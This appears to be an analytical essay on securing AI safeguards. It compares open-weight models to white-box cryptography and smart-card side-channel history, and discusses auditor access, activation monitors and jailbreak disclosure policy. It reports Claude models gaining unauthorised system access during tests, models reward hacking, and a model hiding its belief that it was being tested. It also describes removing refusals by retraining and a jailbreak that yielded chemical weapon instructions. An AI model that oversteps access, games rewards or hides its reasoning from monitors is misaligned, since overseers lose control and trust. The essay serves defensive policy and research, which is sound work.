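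The faster a company blocks jailbreaks, the more often an attacker has to find new ones. Suppose each jailbreak takes him seven hours to find, and the company blocks it after a week. He needs 52 jailbreaks to keep his access for a year, which takes 364 hours. If the model were open-weight, he would need only the first seven hours, because his method would keep working on his copy.

An explanation of the safeguard could save the attacker more time in the first case. Blocking a prompt doesn't necessarily change how refusal works inside the model, so the same explanation might help him find each replacement prompt. If it cut each search from seven hours to three, he would save 208 hours over the year. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that quick repairs can make each jailbreak less valuable to an attacker while making it more valuable to understand the safeguard.

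Frequent repairs also make it harder to study how much effort an attack takes. Companies often don't announce changes to their hosted models, so a researcher who repeats last month's test may be testing a different system.

The comparison with a card fits releasing a model's weights better than running a service. Chip makers pay for thorough tests before they sell a card because they can do little afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the same argument for open-weight models, whose copies developers soon can no longer track or influence. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers offer limited access first, while they can still change the safeguards or decide against a full release.

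### Hiding a key in the attacker's own computer

A stolen bank card keeps its key inside a sealed chip, but an open-weight model runs on a computer that the attacker controls completely. White-box cryptography, which Stanley Chow and three colleagues introduced in 2002, deals with a situation much closer to the model's. It tries to hide a key inside a program that encrypts or decrypts with it, even from a person who runs the program and can read every instruction, inspect the memory and change any value.

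Video streaming companies have a use for such a program. A customer's device has to decrypt a film, but the company doesn't want the customer to extract the key and share it. Mobile payment apps have a similar problem.

Chow's method builds the key into lookup tables and then scrambles them. Suppose part of a cipher adds a secret key to a number from 0 to 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 4. If the key is 1, the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the outputs 1, 2, 3 and 0. The designer randomly relabels the outputs, for example by writing 2 for 0, 0 for 1, 3 for 2 and 1 for 3. The program then contains the table 0, 3, 1, 2, and the next table undoes the relabelling. An attacker who sees only the first table learns nothing about the key, because a key of 2 with a different relabelling could have produced the same table.

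In a real cipher, a scrambled table that combines two bytes has 65,536 entries. Designers therefore split each byte into four-bit halves, because a table that combines two halves needs only 256 entries. This saves memory but weakens the scrambling.

By 2016, cryptographers had broken every published white-box design for a standard cipher, at least in theory. But they needed detailed knowledge of each design, such as where its S-boxes were and how it scrambled the tables. Vendors therefore kept their designs secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, and changed them after a break. According to *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019), the effort needed to reverse engineer the commercial products was an important part of their value.

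In 2016, Joppe Bos, Charles Hubain, Wil Michiels and Philippe Teuwen found a way to attack white-box programs without knowing how the designer scrambled the tables. They ran the programs under tools that programmers normally use to find memory errors, recorded every read and write, and applied differential power analysis to the recordings as if they were power traces. The recordings contain no measurement noise to average away.

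The attack works because the scrambling doesn't hide every correlation. If a designer randomly relabels the 16 possible values of a half-byte, a given output bit should ideally agree with a given input bit for exactly 8 of them, but this happens only 38% of the time. Otherwise the two bits agree too often or too rarely, and an attacker with the right key guess can detect the imbalance. Chow's design also mixes bits together to reduce this problem, but Alpirez Bock and colleagues extended the attack to handle this mixing.

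Bos and Michiels, who worked at the chip maker NXP, reported that the method extracted the keys from all publicly available white-box programs and required little knowledge of cryptography. They hadn't tested commercial products because they knew of no company that had published one as a challenge. They also said masking is not an easy fix, because the attacker can switch off the computer's source of random numbers.

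### The WhibOx contests

Companies had been selling secret white-box designs that outsiders couldn't examine, which is why the organisers of WhibOx started a public contest. Designers submit source code with a hidden key, and anyone can try to extract it. The four contests so far ended as follows:

| Year | Task | Entries | How long the strongest entries lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 28 days |
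| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | three outlasted the contest, but fell soon afterwards |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | almost 5 days |

*Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) describes how the three winning programs from 2019 were broken with a more efficient statistical attack that took account of how data moved through each program.

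The 2021 results show why a lack of fresh randomness is so damaging. ECDSA needs a new secret number for every signature, and anyone who sees two different messages signed with the same number can calculate the key. Since the attacker can control the computer's random number generator, the program has to derive the number from the message instead. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022) report in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* that a simple automated search for repeated numbers broke 60% of the entries.

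The most successful attackers that year didn't try to understand every program, because the designers had made the code so confusing that this would have taken too long. Automated attacks were enough to break nearly all the entries. However, one of the two winning programs was broken only after Barbu and colleagues reverse-engineered it.

### What this suggests about open weights

The contests make it reasonable to expect that a safeguard inside an open-weight model will delay a determined attacker rather than stop him. White-box designers tried to resist an attacker with full control of the program, and their best designs lasted days or weeks. Most developers of open-weight models haven't even designed trained refusal to resist such an attacker.

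The 2016 attack also suggests that a general method can make detailed understanding unnecessary. Vendors had relied on their designs taking a long time to work out, but the attack skipped most of that work. Similarly, retraining can remove a model's refusals without most of the work of understanding how the model produces them.

Understanding how a program worked still helped attackers against the strongest targets, including the winning program that resisted automated attacks in 2021. Bronchain and Standaert found that some steps of their attack on ANSSI's program were trivial to do by hand if they knew the code, but hard to automate without that knowledge, even with machine learning. If developers find ways to make retraining much harder, explanations of how those defences work could become more useful to attackers than explanations of refusal are today.

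White-box vendors have some remedies that developers of open-weight models lack. They can force regular updates, hoping that each version expires before anyone extracts its key. Alpirez Bock and colleagues note that this makes sense only for secrets that soon lose their value, such as the key to a live football broadcast. Vendors can also have a server scramble the program's input and unscramble its output. If the server does both, the 2016 attack doesn't work, but the program no longer computes a standard cipher, which limits its uses. Both remedies depend on systems outside the attacker's computer, whereas a downloaded model runs without contacting its developer.

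The contests are weaker evidence about what is possible in principle. Their rules limited the 2021 programs to 20 megabytes and three seconds per signature, and a language model is thousands of times larger than that. Cryptographers have proved that no method can hide the workings of every possible program, but nobody knows whether this result covers ciphers such as AES. The result also doesn't prove that every safeguard in an open-weight model is easy to remove.

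A white-box program also has to contain its key in some form, because it uses the key every time it runs, whereas a language model can work without dangerous knowledge. The fact that white-box programs fail to hide their keys is therefore no evidence against filtering such knowledge out of the training data. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests.

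## Does publishing knowledge of internals help defenders more than attackers?

As soon as an explanation of a safeguard is published, the developer can use it to repair the safeguard and an attacker can use it to find a way through. Who gains more depends largely on who can access the system and how fast they can change it. The smart card industry faced the same problem in 1998, when Kocher's company made power analysis public.

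### How Kocher disclosed power analysis

Kocher and colleagues announced the attack in an email and put a summary on their company's website. They told readers they could forward the email and discuss the attack with anyone. The email gave a five-step procedure for recovering a DES key and promised more detail soon. It didn't name any affected products, but Kocher and colleagues believed that every smart card on the market was vulnerable.

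Much of the message was useful to defenders. It said that shielding, filtering and added noise can work if attackers can't get hold of the device, but advised against relying on them for a card that an attacker may own. It recommended designing the cryptography on the assumption that the chip will leak. It also warned about a stronger attack that combines readings from several moments, although every device known to be vulnerable to that attack was also vulnerable to the simpler one. A chip maker who followed this advice could avoid spending years on a protection that the next attack would defeat.

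In the short run, publication probably helped attackers more than defenders. Attackers could act on the email at once with only cheap recording equipment, whereas even a maker who had known about the attack beforehand had to design new chips and couldn't change the cards already in people's wallets.

The defenders' gains came later and were uneven. Masking got its first security proof in 1999, and the payment card standard later included keys that change with use. But Kocher wrote in 2005 that most of the products his company tested still failed a basic power analysis test. In 2008, the Bochum researchers broke KeeLoq remotes with a method that had been public for ten years. Makers of bank cards and garage remotes could read the same papers. A likely reason for the difference is that card issuers wanted certificates, which chips with serious leaks couldn't get, while few garage door buyers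 ask about resistance to power analysis.

Not publishing would also have harmed people. British intelligence was already exploiting a side channel in 1956, so some well-funded attackers may have known about leaks in smart cards before the banks that bought the cards did. Secrecy more clearly harmed buyers of MIFARE Classic, because cities chose it before outside experts could warn them how weak its cipher was.

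### Sharing attacks among evaluators

European card evaluators later settled on sharing the details of new attacks among themselves and publishing only outlines. Readers of the outlines learn that a kind of attack exists and roughly how evaluators score it, but have to work out the rest.

Sharing attack descriptions confidentially among laboratories partly solves a problem that Kocher complained about, that makers could shop around for a laboratory that knew less. If every laboratory has the same description of an attack, a chip that fails at one should fail at the others. Makers also get some time to design a protection before the details spread. The evaluators don't expect the secret to last, so they set a cut-off date for scoring the invention of an attack.

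This arrangement disadvantages people outside the group. A bank can read a chip's certificate but can't check the tests behind it, and a university researcher may spend months rediscovering an attack that the laboratories already know. The group also has to be small enough to keep a secret, and its members must stand to lose something if they leak it, such as their place in the certification scheme. Interpretability researchers have no comparable group. They work at many universities and companies and often publish their code, and the 2024 finding about refusal has been public for more than two years.

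### Access for auditors

An auditor can use knowledge of a model's internals without anyone publishing it. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access helps outside testers miss fewer dangerous abilities and raise fewer false alarms. A tester who can only send prompts may miss a dangerous ability because safeguards hide it, or because a query limit leaves too few results. Examining activations or retraining the model lets the tester look for the ability more directly. More time and information also reduce false alarms, since testers can repeat a surprising test and find out what went wrong. Testers often have little time or information. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

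Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it:

| Model access | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | minimal | a minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| Grey-box | substantial | a significant jump in abilities |
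| White-box | comprehensive | a step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

They concede that deeper access creates security risks. A tester who can retrain a model and study its classifiers learns where the classifiers fail, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. A dishonest tester could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Someone who tests for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how between them.

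The remedies Charnock and colleagues suggest are mostly routine in other industries. They include accounts that expire, records of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. A company can also let testers run some white-box analyses through an interface without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits might outweigh the risks, but they base this on published work and discussions with experts, not on figures for how often auditors leak.

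Outside testing has caused harm without any leak. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, and they could reach the internet because a third party had set up its test environment incorrectly. A company that gives outsiders an unprotected model therefore has to trust them to build secure test environments as well as to keep information confidential.

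Other outside reviews carry less risk because the reviewers see much less. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they relied solely on the company's report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But reviewers who see only a company's report can check its reasoning, not its measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams, which would resemble the clear-box tests that Kocher wanted for chips.

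### Monitors that read activations

Developers can also use knowledge of internals to build defences, such as OpenAI's activation classifiers for detecting cyber misuse by customers. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports a clear signal in models' activations when they cheat on a task to get a better score. Goodfire's researchers trained monitors to detect this signal while the model works. Both methods depend on finding a pattern in the activations that reliably accompanies the behaviour.

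A more ambitious tool turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt activation closer to the original. Suppose an activation reflects both the subject of a conversation and the model's belief that the conversation is a test. A description of the subject alone leaves out information needed to rebuild the activation, so training should favour a description that mentions both.

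The training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy but doesn't directly reward them for being true, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. In a separate experiment, AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model trained to misbehave.

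Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their training code, along with finished versions of the tool for popular open models. Anyone can use it on those models to check a safeguard or look for its weaknesses.

Such tools matter more as written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text could miss more of what such a model does. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Its tools inform monitors that Anthropic already runs in production, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

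Even an imperfect monitor can help the developer of a closed model, who can run it on every conversation. Attackers have fewer uses for the same research because they see only the model's answers and can't read its activations. They have more uses for it with an open-weight model, where they can read the activations and don't have to run the monitor.

A company could build these monitors without telling anyone how they work, but publication lets other people correct mistakes and build on the results. After Arditi and colleagues published their finding about refusal, other researchers found more refusal directions, which matters to anyone who had planned a monitor around just one. Abu Shairah and colleagues' defence against erasing the original direction appeared about a year after the attack, and it might not exist if Arditi and colleagues had kept their work private.

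### Judging a finding before publication

Some interpretability findings are riskier to publish than others. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued on the forum LessWrong that researchers should think about this beforehand, and borrowed the idea of a "defender's advantage" from biosecurity. Research into walls probably helps defenders more than attackers, while research into making viruses more capable does the opposite. Some defensive research, such as work on better ventilation, protects people without teaching anyone about viruses, but other defensive research produces knowledge that could also make a weapon more powerful.

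Hobbhahn was mainly worried that interpretability would help companies build more capable AI before they knew how to make it safe. He thought many kinds of interpretability help safety more than capabilities, to differing degrees. In his view, general methods for working out how networks compute help safety clearly more, while a very good understanding of one specific phenomenon may help safety hardly more than capabilities. He expected problems when researchers understand a system well enough to improve it but don't really know why it improved. They could share such results with a selected group, or keep their work private by default.

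Hobbhahn gave the example of Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a small network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule behind them. He thought others might use the analysis to make training faster, but still considered it right to publish. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, because it concerned toy models far from the most advanced systems and any effect on capabilities would be too indirect to really predict.

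Another reader thought the answer varied too much from case to case for a general rule. This reader argued that a tool is more likely to do harm if it yields little information, if the model it examines is very capable, and if the computer that holds the model is poorly secured. The reader also wanted good tools kept off the internet, because a future AI could learn about them from its training data and use them against the researchers. A third reader pointed out that this danger is different from the one Hobbhahn had in mind.

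Neither of them was discussing people who try to defeat safeguards, and the preference for general methods may be wrong when such people are the danger. Suppose one researcher publishes the direction that controls refusal in a particular model, and another publishes a way of finding it in any model. The general method probably teaches defenders more. But it is also more useful to an attacker, who can use it on next year's models, while the single direction is of little use once the weights change.

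For safeguards, it seems more useful to ask whether defenders can act on a finding before attackers do, and whether attackers could get the same result without it. Defenders probably couldn't act first on the 2024 finding about refusal, at least for models that people had already downloaded. But the finding seems to have added little to what attackers could do, because retraining was already a cheap way to remove refusals. A finding that helped attackers get past the safeguards of a strong closed system would deserve more caution, even if it were less interesting scientifically.

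### Reporting a jailbreak

Software companies handle this kind of conflict through a standard procedure called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it a limited time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can inform all of them. The best-known coordinator, CERT/CC at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this since 1988.

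In September 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggested how developers could adapt bounty and disclosure programmes from software security to AI safeguards. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* introduces the work, and the trade publication Professional Security gives the proposed names as Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. In software security, a bounty programme pays people for valid reports, while a disclosure programme usually offers recognition and protection from prosecution.

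Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the two agencies' advice that developers should define what counts as a successful bypass, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The agencies warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left several difficult questions open, including how public the programmes should be and how to handle an attack that works on more than one company's model.

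Many AI companies don't have even the ordinary kind of programme. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked for the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Where policies did cover such risks, they rarely accepted jailbreaks:

| Kind of flaw | How often it was in scope |
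|---|---|
| Copying a model through its outputs | 90% |
| Hidden instructions that hijack a model | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |

These companies were more willing to hear about threats to their own property than about harmful answers. But the 36% figure makes the developers of large models look worse than they are. Only 8% of the companies that provide models had no channel, compared with 68% of those that offer data science platforms, which outsiders often find harder to reach. A channel is still of little use for reporting jailbreaks if its rules exclude them.

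In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the problem from experience. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. He has contacts at the companies, but says the companies dispute how serious his findings are and don't guarantee to act on them.

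OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed. Such an agreement keeps a working attack away from criminals, but it can keep the public from learning how often safeguards fail. It also leaves unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic later opened a separate channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that does not require a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

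Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would grade reports by a common standard, notify every affected company at once, and help researchers publish after a limited delay. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix its models, so buyers could compare companies. A group of American universities has released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but companies don't have to respond to them.

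Google objects that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, so a disclosure programme is the wrong solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen only a few examples. Developers may also come to rely less on outside reports. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it has met its goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. Anthropic judged this itself by comparing the system with bounties for attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. The result is little evidence about smaller developers that can't afford such a system.

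### When a delay helps

The benefit of delaying publication depends on what happens during the delay. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak of a hosted model, the company blocks it after 30 days, and the researcher publishes after 90. By then the jailbreak no longer works. If the researcher had published immediately, attackers would have had 30 days to use it. The delay protects the public unless somebody else finds the same jailbreak in the first 30 days.

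Now suppose the jailbreak works on an open-weight model that people have downloaded and will use for another three years. The developer can fix the next version, but the existing copies don't change. Delaying publication by 90 days gives attackers 33 months to use the published jailbreak instead of 36.

Some defenders can still use those three months. A company that hosts the open-weight model for customers can add a classifier, and the developer of a similar closed model can check whether the jailbreak also works on that model. Both need to know about the jailbreak first, so a coordinator who can contact many companies is more useful here than a private agreement with one.

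A published explanation of how a safeguard works is harder for a company to respond to than a single jailbreak. Georgetown University's CSET, which studies technology and security policy, notes that flaws in machine learning are often harder to pin down than ordinary software flaws, because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes the model. A company may be able to block one prompt in a few days, but fixing a weakness in how a model refuses could require new training, which may not be finished before a 90-day publication delay ends.

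Researchers could follow the card evaluators' example and publish an outline of a finding while withholding the details. This would give defenders the most time when the model is closed, because outsiders can't easily reconstruct what is missing. If the model is open-weight, other researchers can examine the same weights, and they already know from the outline what to look for.
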